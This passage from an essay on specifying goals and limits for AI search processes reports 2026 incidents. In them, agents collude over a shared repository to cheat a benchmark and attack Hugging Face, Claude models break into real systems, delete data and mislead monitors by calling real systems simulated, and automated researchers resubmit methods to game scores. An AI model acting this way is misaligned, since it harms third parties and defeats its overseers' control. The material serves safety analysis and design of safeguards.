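The July 2026 incident involved far more agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they all installed software from the same internal repository, and some began leaving messages there. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. The agents put much of their effort into finding a general way to cheat, which led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

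The benchmark's designers estimate that agents cannot break into 30–40% of its target programs by the specified route, so an agent assigned one of these had a strong incentive to look for another way to score. Some agents also had budgets that lasted for days, which METR considers one reason they could organise such ambitious projects. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. They recognised that the attack was out of scope, but wanted to help the other agents and expected the results to be useful.

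The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they did not simply submit them because they believed that OpenAI would check how each agent had obtained its flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the flags would have earned full marks. The rule about method did influence the agents, but it led them to put their effort into deceiving a check that did not exist.

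OpenAI also had an earlier warning, when the system crashed in early July. Rogero reports that only then did the company notice that its models had been misusing the repository for over two months. OpenAI fixed the weakness that had given agents administrator rights, moved to a fresh copy of the repository and restarted the experiments on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages again the next day. The fix removed one way of gaining control, but the agents could still reach one another through a shared service.

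### Claude and the real internet

In the Claude incidents, one outside partner had built all the exercises, and Anthropic left the tasks open-ended, with no prescribed method. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reports that it had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error left a connection open. "No internet access" described the environment, and none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. Once the description turned out to be false, the models had no explicit rule about what to leave alone.

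Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository. The repository removed it within the hour, but 15 outside machines had already installed it. The model kept describing the internet around it as simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name almost matched the fictional target's. It downloaded user data and deleted records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task did not work. It then broke into a third party's machine.

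Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of runs and found three incidents. It found a fourth, from January, only in August, after discovering that the search had missed some runs with internet access. A later search of 481 million records found nothing else of similar severity. A principal who relies on logs to discover breaches may therefore not learn of them until months later.

Careful isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but some tasks need internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions in that test too.

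Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases on live websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude ran commands on a server with a basic security flaw, submitted a sensitive form, obtained data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its own page-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. An agent with permission to visit a website can usually also submit its forms, so a limit on which sites it can visit does not replace a limit on what it can send.

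Ordinary users complain of similar behaviour. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want* collects 3,607 reports from public posts, and an AI classifier labelled 17.2% of them as destructive actions, 6.6% as unauthorised access and 2.0% as unauthorised communication. These figures don't show how often agents do these things, because nobody has verified the reports and people are more likely to notice and post about a deleted folder than an unauthorised message.

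### Limits in words and built-in limits

A limit stated in words works only if the searcher follows it, and its influence can fade quickly. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, in 55% when one turn of its own work came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A single sentence at the start of a search lasting several days is weak protection, so it makes sense for the software that runs the agent to repeat the limits before every risky action.

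The content of the rule matters too. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's system in about 69% of unmodified replays. Evidence that the company was a long-established business hardly changed that rate. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining cases involved only reading, without changing anything. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The model already knew that the company was real, so the useful information was that the model lacked permission. A principal should list what is in scope and state that everything else is out of scope, even if the searcher can reach it or it seems simulated.

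A built-in limit works whether or not the searcher agrees with it. Each of the four limits has a version in words and a version that the principal can enforce:

| Limit | In words | Built in | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | "Write only in this folder" | An account that cannot write anywhere else | The searcher overwrites good results inside the folder |
| Reach | A list of permitted systems | No network, or a filter that allows only those systems | The filter has a mistake, or a permitted system leads to others |
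| Spending | "Use at most $1,000" | A cap enforced by the service that sends the bill | The cap applies to each agent and not to the whole search |
| Sending | "Send nothing without approval" | No passwords for email or publishing, and a queue that a person reviews | A permitted web request carries data out |

People can easily overlook the difference between a cap on each agent and a cap on the whole search. If each of 20,000 agents may spend $50, together they may spend $1 million.

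Some principals place a monitor between the searcher and its tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier can refuse an action before it runs. After three refusals in a row, it asks the user. In tests on the records of three incidents, the classifier would have refused 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by an unreleased research model, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary exercise. A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Another of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it saw only the actions, but about 1% when it could also read the reasoning, in which the model described everything as simulated.

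Built-in limits failed in both sets of 2026 security incidents, through a misconfigured connection and a shared repository. When such limits fail, the written instructions are the remaining protection. Instructions can also make distinctions that permissions cannot, such as between submitting a harmless form and sending a false report to an authority. But the principal should not rely on instructions alone where a permission can enforce the limit.

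As in programming tasks, an agent also needs a permitted way to give up. In the original run, the research model lost its target, went looking for it and attacked other people's systems. In the replays, Anthropic told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, and the model did so every time within four turns of losing its target. The experience with Opus 4.6 suggests testing the stop command before the search begins.

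### Published rules on autonomy

AI companies also train general limits into their models, which apply even if the principal writes none. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, contains a rule on the scope of autonomy. In the version of 27 October 2025, an assistant that acts for long periods without approval at each step must stay within a scope that it shares with the user. Such a scope can cover:

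- the intermediate goals the assistant may pursue
- acceptable side effects, including time and money spent
- the tools, data and access it may use
- when it must pause for clarification or approval.

The scope must also include a time or condition at which the assistant stops unless somebody renews the scope. These requirements are close to the side-effect limits, budget and stopping conditions of a full task specification, and a principal can use them as a checklist. If the principal leaves gaps, OpenAI expects the model to fill them in while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

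The *Model Spec* also ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's first, then developers', then users'. Text that arrives through a tool has no authority by default, so the assistant should not treat instructions on a web page as orders. The same principle should apply to a message board, but the agents in the July incident accepted hundreds of assignments from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the document.

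Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to be especially wary of concluding that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard does not apply. It also says that reporting that a task is impossible is much better than getting around a safeguard. Mythos 5 did the opposite on both points. A principal can learn from published rules what the developer was aiming for, but should set permissions as if the model might ignore those rules.

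### Safety specifications for teams of agents

When several agents divide up a task, a limit on the whole system may not be assigned to any of them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

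The safety and cost goals were incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each brings the average cost to $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose which goal to give up, and teams gave up safety more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, but only about one point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6.

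Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program and more likely to ignore or explain away problems outside their own part. Reviewing one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

In another version, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and shared it with every programmer before dividing up the work. The specification alone helped only a little, and not consistently. Putting one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, worked better, but the benefit varied across models. Doing both was the most reliable and brought every model's teams back to about the level of a single agent.

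The study used only Anthropic models. Its safety goal concerned the quality of the product, and it did not test limits on access or spending. Still, the same problem could easily arise with a shared budget or server, where each agent's use looks reasonable and nobody watches the total. A principal who delegates to a team should therefore write down each shared limit and name an agent or person to enforce it. An agent that enforces a limit should not be able to relax it, because one mistake by that agent could then let the whole team exceed the limit.

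### What tight limits cost a search

Some limits hardly hinder a search. A search for a cap set needs only a processor, an evaluator and a language model, so the principal can run every candidate program without a network connection and lose no good answers. Isolation is more of a hindrance when the searcher needs to read existing work. Several of Aletheia's correct solutions to Erdős problems came from existing papers, and a searcher cut off from the literature might spend weeks rediscovering a known result. A local copy of the relevant papers and software libraries provides most of the benefit of a live connection, although it will lack the newest work.

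A tight budget can end a search before it finds a rare success. FunSearch found record cap sets in four of 140 runs. At that rate, a principal who stopped after ten independent runs would have had about a 25% chance of finding one, compared with about 94% after 100. It is therefore better to cap computation generously and strictly limit everything that affects other people.

Requiring a person to approve every action is rarely practical. The Opus 4.7 run that attacked the real company contained about 2,000 actions, and approving them at one minute each would have taken about 35 hours. Reviewers who see so many harmless requests are also likely to start approving them without reading them. Approval works better for the few actions the principal cannot undo, such as deleting the only copy of a dataset, paying money or sending something to an outsider.

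A more cautious model may also be less useful. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible. Anthropic released the version without this practice, because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the practice made the model lazier. It now considers that decision a mistake and no longer believes the practice was particularly responsible for the laziness. In a later simulation of tasks that the model could not complete inside its permitted environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, never tried.

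For most searches, a reasonable starting point is to let the searcher read widely from local copies, write only in its own workspace, and send nothing out without approval. If it needs more access, it can ask the principal, who can grant it for one named system and a fixed time.

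## What can be left open: methods, representations and intermediate goals

A principal who has decided how to check the result and what the search may touch still has to decide how much of the search itself to prescribe. They could dictate the method, the form of the answer, or milestones along the way. They can safely leave the method to the searcher if three conditions hold:

- Someone can check the result without knowing how the searcher found it.
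- The search cannot affect anything outside its limits.
- The method is not part of what the principal wants.

An isolated search for a Lean proof meets all three if the principal only wants to know whether a theorem is true.

Two Anthropic experiments with teams of Claude agents, called automated alignment researchers, include cases where these conditions fail. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents devise training methods to reduce ten faults in other models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs.

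Checking only the result was not enough when scores were noisy. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. A score doesn't show whether it came from the first submission or the tenth, so the principal needs to know how many times the agent submitted. Confinement failed in the other experiment, where agents used the scoring service to recover some of the hidden answers.

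In another task from the same experiment, the researchers wanted a method for using a weak model to train a stronger one. The agents had to train the stronger model to label solutions to programming problems as right or wrong. Some agents instead wrote tests and ran the solutions. Their labels did not depend on either model, so these agents learned nothing about how a weak model can train a stronger one.

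A principal who wants a method should treat the method itself as the candidate and test it on new problems. Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had found using chat preference data and tested them on mathematics and programming. One worked on both, but the other failed on programming.

### Searching for novelty instead of the goal

Rewarding progress towards a goal can lead a search into a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In one version, a network scored higher the closer its robot finished to the exit. In the other, called novelty search, the score ignored the exit and rewarded a robot for finishing where no earlier robot had finished. Novelty search works as follows:

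1. Run each network and record the robot's final position, x.
2. Find the k nearest positions, μ₁ to μₖ, among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones. The novelty score is the average distance to them, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ).
3. Add x to the archive if ρ(x) is above a threshold.
4. Produce new networks from those with the highest scores, and repeat until a robot finishes within five units of the exit.

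If k is 3, a robot that finishes 3, 4 and 5 units from its nearest predecessors scores 4, the average of those distances. A robot that finishes in a dead end right beside the exit scores only 0.2 if its nearest predecessors finished 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 units away.

As a control, Lehman and Stanley also gave networks random scores. The table shows how many runs found a way through.

| Maze | Novelty search | Search for the exit | Random scores |
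|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, dead ends lead towards the exit, and a robot has to go through places with much lower scores to get out. Rewarding closeness to the exit worked no better there than assigning random scores. In the medium maze, rewarding closeness and novelty search both always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials.

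Novelty search drops only the reward for partial progress and keeps a fixed acceptance criterion, since it stops only when a robot reaches the exit. The principal also has to choose which differences count as new. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because places on opposite sides of the exit could count as the same. Removing two outer walls reduced success even further, because robots could then earn novelty scores by wandering in new directions outside the maze without learning anything about getting through it.

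Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, propose that for most ambitious objectives, rewarding progress toward the objective does not lead a search to it. Their maze experiments are weak evidence for such a general claim, because they designed the mazes with misleading dead ends. Novelty search also did better than objective-based search at making a simulated two-legged robot walk, which is more convincing. But rewarding partial progress worked well for AlphaEvolve on the touching cylinders problem. It therefore seems sensible to start with a score for partial progress, and to try novelty search if separate runs keep stalling at the same point.

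### Fixing the kinds of variety

A principal may want good designs of many different kinds. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes an algorithm for this called MAP-Elites. The principal leaves the design itself open but chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few dimensions of variety, such as height and weight. They divide each dimension into ranges, which gives a grid of cells.

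The algorithm starts with random designs and puts each in the cell that matches its height and weight. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, alters a copy of the design there, and measures the result. The new design goes into the cell that matches its own height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. The final grid contains the fastest robot found for each combination of height and weight. It keeps the fastest heavy robot even if a lighter one is faster, whereas a trade-off curve between speed and weight would leave that heavy robot out.

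This helps when the principal cares about a property but doesn't know how much of it to ask for. In an earlier project, Clune and others wanted evolved soft robots to use more of a stiff, bone-like material. Changing the settings rarely worked. Rewarding its use might have led the search to use too much, and nobody knew the right amount. If the amount of the material is one of the dimensions, the search returns the best robot at every level and the principal can choose afterwards.

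Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with three other methods on a pattern-recognition task, running each 20 times. MAP-Elites filled more of the grid and also found a better single network than a search that selected only for performance. They call these data preliminary and suggest an explanation similar to the one for the maze. Good designs often had ancestors in distant cells, and a search for the single best design would have discarded those ancestors.

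The grid can take a lot of computation to fill. With ten ranges per dimension, three dimensions give 1,000 cells and six give a million. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, acknowledge that MAP-Elites needs a large number of evaluations. A principal with a slow evaluator should probably choose only two or three dimensions.

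### An antenna specified by its performance

*Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) describes an antenna design that flew in space. The team specified the performance the antenna needed and let two evolutionary algorithms find the shape. One evolved a branching set of construction steps, and the other evolved a list of numbers. The team built the best antenna from each algorithm, and both outperformed the one the mission's contractor had designed by hand.

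The spacecraft's orbit then changed, which altered the antenna's requirements. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary, reports that the algorithms needed only minimal changes, mostly to the scoring functions. A specification that had fixed the antenna's shape would have needed much more rewriting. The redesign took less than a month, according to SpaceRef's *'Borg' Computer Collective Designs NASA Space Antenna*, and the three satellites were in orbit by March 2006.

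The engineers still chose how to represent an antenna, and that choice limits a search as much as a grammar limits program synthesis. A list of numbers can describe only the family of shapes its author had in mind. They used two representations, which gave some protection against a poor choice.

### Agents that run their own search

Designers of evolutionary searches have little evidence to guide their choice of selection rule. *AgentDiscover* (October 2026) cites a comparison of 30 fixed strategies with equal budgets, in which none reliably beat a simple baseline across models and problems.

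AgentDiscover's coding agent chooses its own strategy. It can query a database of all earlier attempts, run its own experiments and write its own tools. The evaluator stays out of its reach on a separate server, and the budget stays fixed. In one task, AgentDiscover and four other systems, all using Claude Opus 5, had to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible:

| System | What chooses the strategy | Cycles after $25 | Cycles after $100 |
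|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | A fixed rule | 1,248 | 1,174 |
| ShinkaEvolve | A fixed rule | 1,344 | 1,187 |
| EvoX | A rule that changes during the run | 1,225 | 1,098 |
| CORAL | Agents | 1,257 | 1,148 |
| AgentDiscover | An agent | 1,016 | 960 |

AgentDiscover did better with $25 than any of the other systems did with $100. Letting agents run the search cannot alone explain this result, because CORAL also does so and EvoX beat CORAL at both budgets. The researchers attribute AgentDiscover's lead over CORAL to its database and to regular restarts, which give the agent a fresh view of the problem. Each figure comes from a single run, and nobody has analysed which strategies the agent used.

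### Workflows and starting ideas

Anthropic's experiments tested how much direction such agents need. Wen and colleagues scored each method by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak teacher and a student trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% within five days. That figure is probably too high, because they could submit results as often as they liked.

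In development runs, a fixed workflow from proposal to analysis made the agents perform worse because it pushed them into full training runs when a quick experiment could have exposed a bad idea. A list of specific ideas, which Claude had written in advance, did even more harm. Giving each agent a different, vague direction, which Anthropic calls "intentionally ambiguous", worked better. One agent might get a suggestion to use interpretability tools, and another to reweight the data. Without such directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and made slower progress. The comparison of directions was one of the main experiments, but the findings on workflows and specific ideas are informal.

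Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, and started one run from each idea. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully and then improve it, but could abandon it after a fair trial if something else clearly worked better. These runs performed about as well as another 30 that had no starting idea. Giving five agents in the same team different human ideas did not help either.

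Both groups began by reading the same survey of published work, so this result does not show that human knowledge is useless to the agents. In one test, agents closed 29% of the safety gap with the survey and 21% without it, although each condition was run only once. An expert's idea seems to add little once the agent has read the literature.

Agents left to themselves also tend to follow the literature. For the problem of agreeing with users' mistakes, 98% of the methods they proposed used the same basic technique. A principal who wants an unusual method may have to ask for one. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a model judged sufficiently novel, the agents' scores matched or beat those of ordinary runs on both problems tested. But in separate audits, the novel method did much better on one problem and worse on the other.

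### Advice that changed what AlphaEvolve found

The evidence from AlphaEvolve is more favourable to guidance. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always performed much better for users who were experts in the problem, and that insightful advice almost always improved the result.

One experiment concerned Nikodym sets. Take a plane of q² points over a finite field with q elements. A Nikodym set N is a set of points such that every point x in the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to N. The aim is to make N as small as possible. When q is a perfect square, mathematicians know how to build sets of size

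q² − q^(3/2) + O(q log q),

where the last term is an error of at most the order of q log q.

Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found only sets of size q² − O(q log q). Georgiev and colleagues then repeated the experiment and told it that the smaller size was possible, without giving it a method. It immediately found sets smaller than q² by a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually reached the known size. For q = 101² = 10,201, q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about 1,030,000, so the hint made the reduction about 11 times as large, ignoring constant factors.

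Withholding information sometimes helped. Georgiev and colleagues wanted some programs to work for every problem size n, rather than find one good object of a given size. These programs generalised better when the researchers showed AlphaEvolve its previous best solutions only for small n. With fewer examples to copy, it was more likely to find the underlying pattern. So the data shown to the searcher can guide the search as much as any instruction.

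### Offering advice without requiring it

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The hint about Nikodym sets gave AlphaEvolve a fact it was not using. Chen and colleagues' agents had already read much of what an expert might have told them. Wen and colleagues' fixed workflow added no information about the problem and stopped the agents from adapting to what they learned.

Advice belongs in the specification when it contains something the searcher may not know, but the searcher should usually be free to drop it. AgentDiscover can provide such advice through a second agent, which reviews each session and writes notes for the next one. In 15 paired comparisons, an agent with the notes beat the previous best score within two attempts 73% of the time, compared with 33% without them. The runs with notes ended ahead in ten pairs, level in two and behind in three.

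The wording should make clear how binding each item is:

| What the principal knows | How to put it in the specification |
|---|---|
| A bound that others have already reached | As a fact in the problem statement |
| A method that an expert finds promising | As a suggestion that the searcher may drop after a fair trial |
| A milestone that may lie on the way | As something to report, with no effect on acceptance |
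| A property that the answer must have | As a hard constraint |

The principal should label a bound as a guess if they only hope it can be reached. Presenting an impossible target as attainable gives the AI more reason to look for a flaw in the evaluator.

Permission to drop advice may not be enough with every system. AlphaEvolve tends to refine a suggestion as far as it can while keeping the main idea, so bad advice could hold back a whole run. A principal who is unsure about the advice can start some runs with it and some without, as Chen and colleagues did.

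### The price of a readable answer

A principal can also require an answer in a particular form, such as a program that people can read and run, but this can exclude good answers. Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of an Explanation*, measured this effect on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid.

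In one group of runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to produce only the finished grid. In the others, it had to write a program that turns each input grid into its output, using a set of 91 functions the researchers had designed for such puzzles. Some of these runs sampled up to 16 programs, and others improved sampled programs through an evolutionary search. Anyone can check such a program by running it on the example pairs.

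| Result | Puzzles out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Solved with the grid alone | 93 |
| Solved by the best approach that required a program | 68 |
| Solved only with the grid alone | 28 |
| Solved only with a program | 7 |

Requiring a program therefore reduced the number of puzzles solved by 25. Part of that difference may be due to the number of model calls. The runs without programs averaged 16.7 calls per puzzle, while the evolutionary runs, which gave the best result with programs, averaged about eight despite a budget of 16. In a repeat with a newer model, the difference grew to more than 30 puzzles.

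For 27 of the 28 puzzles solved only with the grid alone, at least one run found a program that reproduced every example pair but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. A readable program can implement the wrong rule, so it needs a held-out test as much as any other candidate.

Part of the loss in performance came from requiring a program and part from restricting its language, and the principal can impose the first requirement without the second. The model solved more puzzles at every sampling budget when it could write ordinary Python. An evolutionary search that improved the programs closed most of this gap, because the restricted language's building blocks were easier to recombine. With two sampled programs per puzzle, the search raised the average score from 49.2 to 58.4 in the restricted language and from 54.2 to 60.3 in Python.

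Requiring programs also saved some money, because a run could stop once it had two different programs that fitted all the examples. With a budget of 16 calls, this left 38% of the calls unused under plain sampling and 49% under evolutionary search. A run that produced only grids could not stop early in this way, because it had nothing to check against the examples.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to search for decoders, programs that correct errors in a quantum computer. The best decoder it found in a restricted language failed 4.26% of the time and took 53 milliseconds per run. In ordinary Python, it found one that failed only 1.95% of the time but took 168 milliseconds, too slow for fast real-time use. Rewriting a standard decoder in the restricted language also unexpectedly exposed a setting that the usual software does not offer, and using it cut the error rate from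 47.66% to 5.15%.

The principal can estimate whether a readable answer is worth getting fewer correct ones. With the figures from the puzzles, and if wrong answers do no harm, requiring a program is worthwhile only when a correct answer with a program is worth at least 93/68, or about 1.37, times as much as a correct answer without one. It could easily be worth that much if the program will run on many new inputs, if engineers have to maintain it, or if mathematicians want to build on the idea. AlphaEvolve's constructions of Nikodym sets in three dimensions were complicated and not the best possible, but people could study them, simplify them and find a better one. The requirement is harder to justify for a packing or a cap set, where a short program can check everything the principal asked for.

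There are also easier ways to get an explanation. Chen and colleagues let their agents use almost any training method, but each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results. A separate model rejected the method if the code differed materially from the description. The principal then knows what the agent did, though not necessarily why it worked. A principal who needs a good answer soon but can wait for an explanation can accept the answer in any form the evaluator can check, and specify the explanation as a second task with its own budget.

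## When success cannot be written down in advance

A principal can leave the method open if someone can check the result, but for some results nobody can write the check in advance. A mathematician may want an interesting theorem, a laboratory a promising research direction, and a manufacturer an elegant lamp. All three might recognise a good answer when they see it but be unable to state the rule they would use. Stuhlmüller, who founded the research organisation Ought, gives an example in a talk on delegating such work. Anyone can see who won a game of Go, but someone asked to design a great board game first has to work out what "great" means.

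### Control and creativity

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that open-ended search involves a tension between creativity and control, and that designers can lose control at two points. First, designers can only guess which explicit incentives will lead the search to their ideal objective, meaning what they really want. Second, if the search produces agents that can learn, those agents develop incentives of their own. Biological evolution illustrates both problems. It selected only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced human intelligence. It also gave people a hunger that kept their ancestors alive, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

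Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies that want the same new technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that could help someone build a weapon. In the other, a central agency assigns the work and restricts what scientists may share, which could keep the technology from being discovered at all. They don't claim to know the right balance, and their examples from biology point both ways. Breeders tamed foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc and did nothing to solve the problem they were brought in for.

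Later work offers some ways to keep control. If the principal is the observer in Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, the search has to produce results that the principal can learn from. Other researchers have built a search guided by a learned model of human judgement, which Ecoffet and colleagues had only suggested.

### Examples of good and bad results

The simplest substitute for a written criterion is a set of examples. The principal can put them in the prompt, or compare pairs of results and have a model learn from the choices. A common preference model gives each result a score r and assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

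P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two results with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a result that scores 2 higher than another has about an 88% chance of being chosen over it. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the principal's recorded choices, and the search then tries to raise the score, r. The principal never has to explain a choice, but r is still a proxy, and it is reliable only for results similar to those the principal compared.

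Examples in a prompt may not be enough to convey what counts as success. Epoch AI tests models on its own everyday work and grades them by the standards it applies to its staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite receiving many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one. The examples may have fallen short because a finished chart does not show what its designer left out. Showing a rejected chart beside an accepted one made from the same data would make those omissions much clearer.

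Examples can also help the judge. For the Remote Labor Index, people compare an AI's work on real freelance projects, such as architecture and video, with a paid professional's work on the same project. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5's work was at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index was released. The judges could compare two building designs without a definition of good architecture. But this method needs a finished human example for every task, and a principal with a new problem won't have one.

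### A language model as judge of interestingness

An agent in a simulated world might learn to collect one log, then two, then three. Each task is new and learnable, so a search that rewards only novelty and learnability could keep producing such tasks forever. *OMNI* (2023) addresses this by asking a foundation model, a large model trained on human-generated data, which of the learnable tasks are interesting. The paper argues that such a model has picked up human notions of interestingness that nobody has managed to define.

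*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) adds a second check, which runs after the system has generated a new task:

1. The system picks a few related tasks from an archive and uses them to write a new task, including the code for its environment.
2. It retrieves the most similar tasks from the whole archive.
3. A model compares the new task with these and judges whether it is interesting, for example because it is surprising or worthwhile.

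The second check is useful because the archive is too long for the generator to read, and because models are often better at evaluating solutions than producing them. The model's judgement replaces the distance measure that a person has to define in novelty search.

A model trained on past work may undervalue an idea that breaks with it. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the potential of deep neural networks was unclear to AI researchers for many years, so a judge trained on papers from that time might well have dismissed them. A searcher can also learn to manipulate the judge, as AlphaEvolve did with the guards in its logic puzzle. It therefore seems safer to let a model remove duplicates and trivial variants and have a person choose among the rest.

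### Inverse reward design

The principal can also write an imperfect goal and have the searcher treat it as evidence about the real one. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed this in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The approach gives the searcher a way to reason about the gaps that, according to the incomplete-contracts argument, every stated reward contains.

Let w̃ be the stated goal, w the true goal, and M the situations the principal had in mind when writing w̃. By Bayes' rule,

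P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M) · P(w).

The method assumes that people tend to write goals that would work well in the situations they are thinking of:

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β · V(w̃; w, M)).

Here V is the value, judged by the true goal, of what a searcher would produce in M by maximising the stated goal. A larger β means the principal chooses the stated goal more carefully.

Suppose the lamp manufacturer has two existing lamps in mind. Lamp A scores 3 for simplicity and 1 for lightness, lamp B scores 1 and 3, and both stay cool. The manufacturer can ask for simplicity, which would select A, or for lightness, which would select B, and asks for simplicity. The searcher considers four possible true goals and starts by giving each a probability of 0.25. Two of them include a penalty of 10 for a lamp that is too hot to touch. With β = 1, the calculation is as follows:

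| Possible true goal | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of asking for simplicity | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Simplicity, with heat penalty | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Lightness | 1 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Lightness, with heat penalty | 1 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The request is good evidence that the manufacturer values simplicity over lightness. It gives no evidence about heat, because neither lamp was hot. The search then finds lamp C, which scores 5 for simplicity and 1 for lightness but has a bare bulb that burns anyone who touches it. A searcher that took the request literally would return C. But C is worth about −0.5 when averaged over the four goals, and A is worth about 2.8, so a searcher using inverse reward design returns A.

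In the 2017 experiments, simulated agents avoided lava that the designer had not considered when writing the reward, by planning for the worst of the plausible goals. That caution is a drawback in an open-ended search, because a discovery is likely to have features that the principal never considered. The searcher also has to recognize that heat might matter before it can be uncertain about how much. The method therefore still needs a list of what might matter, although the principal no longer has to say how much each item matters.

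### Human selection at checkpoints

A person can also choose among candidates while the search is running, as animal breeders do. Ecoffet and colleagues cite early experiments in which human input made novelty search more efficient, but warn that the time people must spend can make this impractical on a large scale. Reviewing 10,000 candidates at one minute each would take about 167 hours. Reviewing a dozen at each of 20 checkpoints would take four hours, but an automatic filter would have to choose each dozen. Including two or three randomly chosen rejects each time would give the principal some idea of what the filter is discarding.

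Selecting an answer on sight works only if the principal can tell a good answer from one that merely sounds good. For harder cases, Stuhlmüller describes factored evaluation, in which the judge breaks a question into smaller ones until the answers are easy to compare. In one demonstration, the judge had not read an article about Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp. Two experts had read it, and one tried to mislead the judge about whether the plan could have worked.

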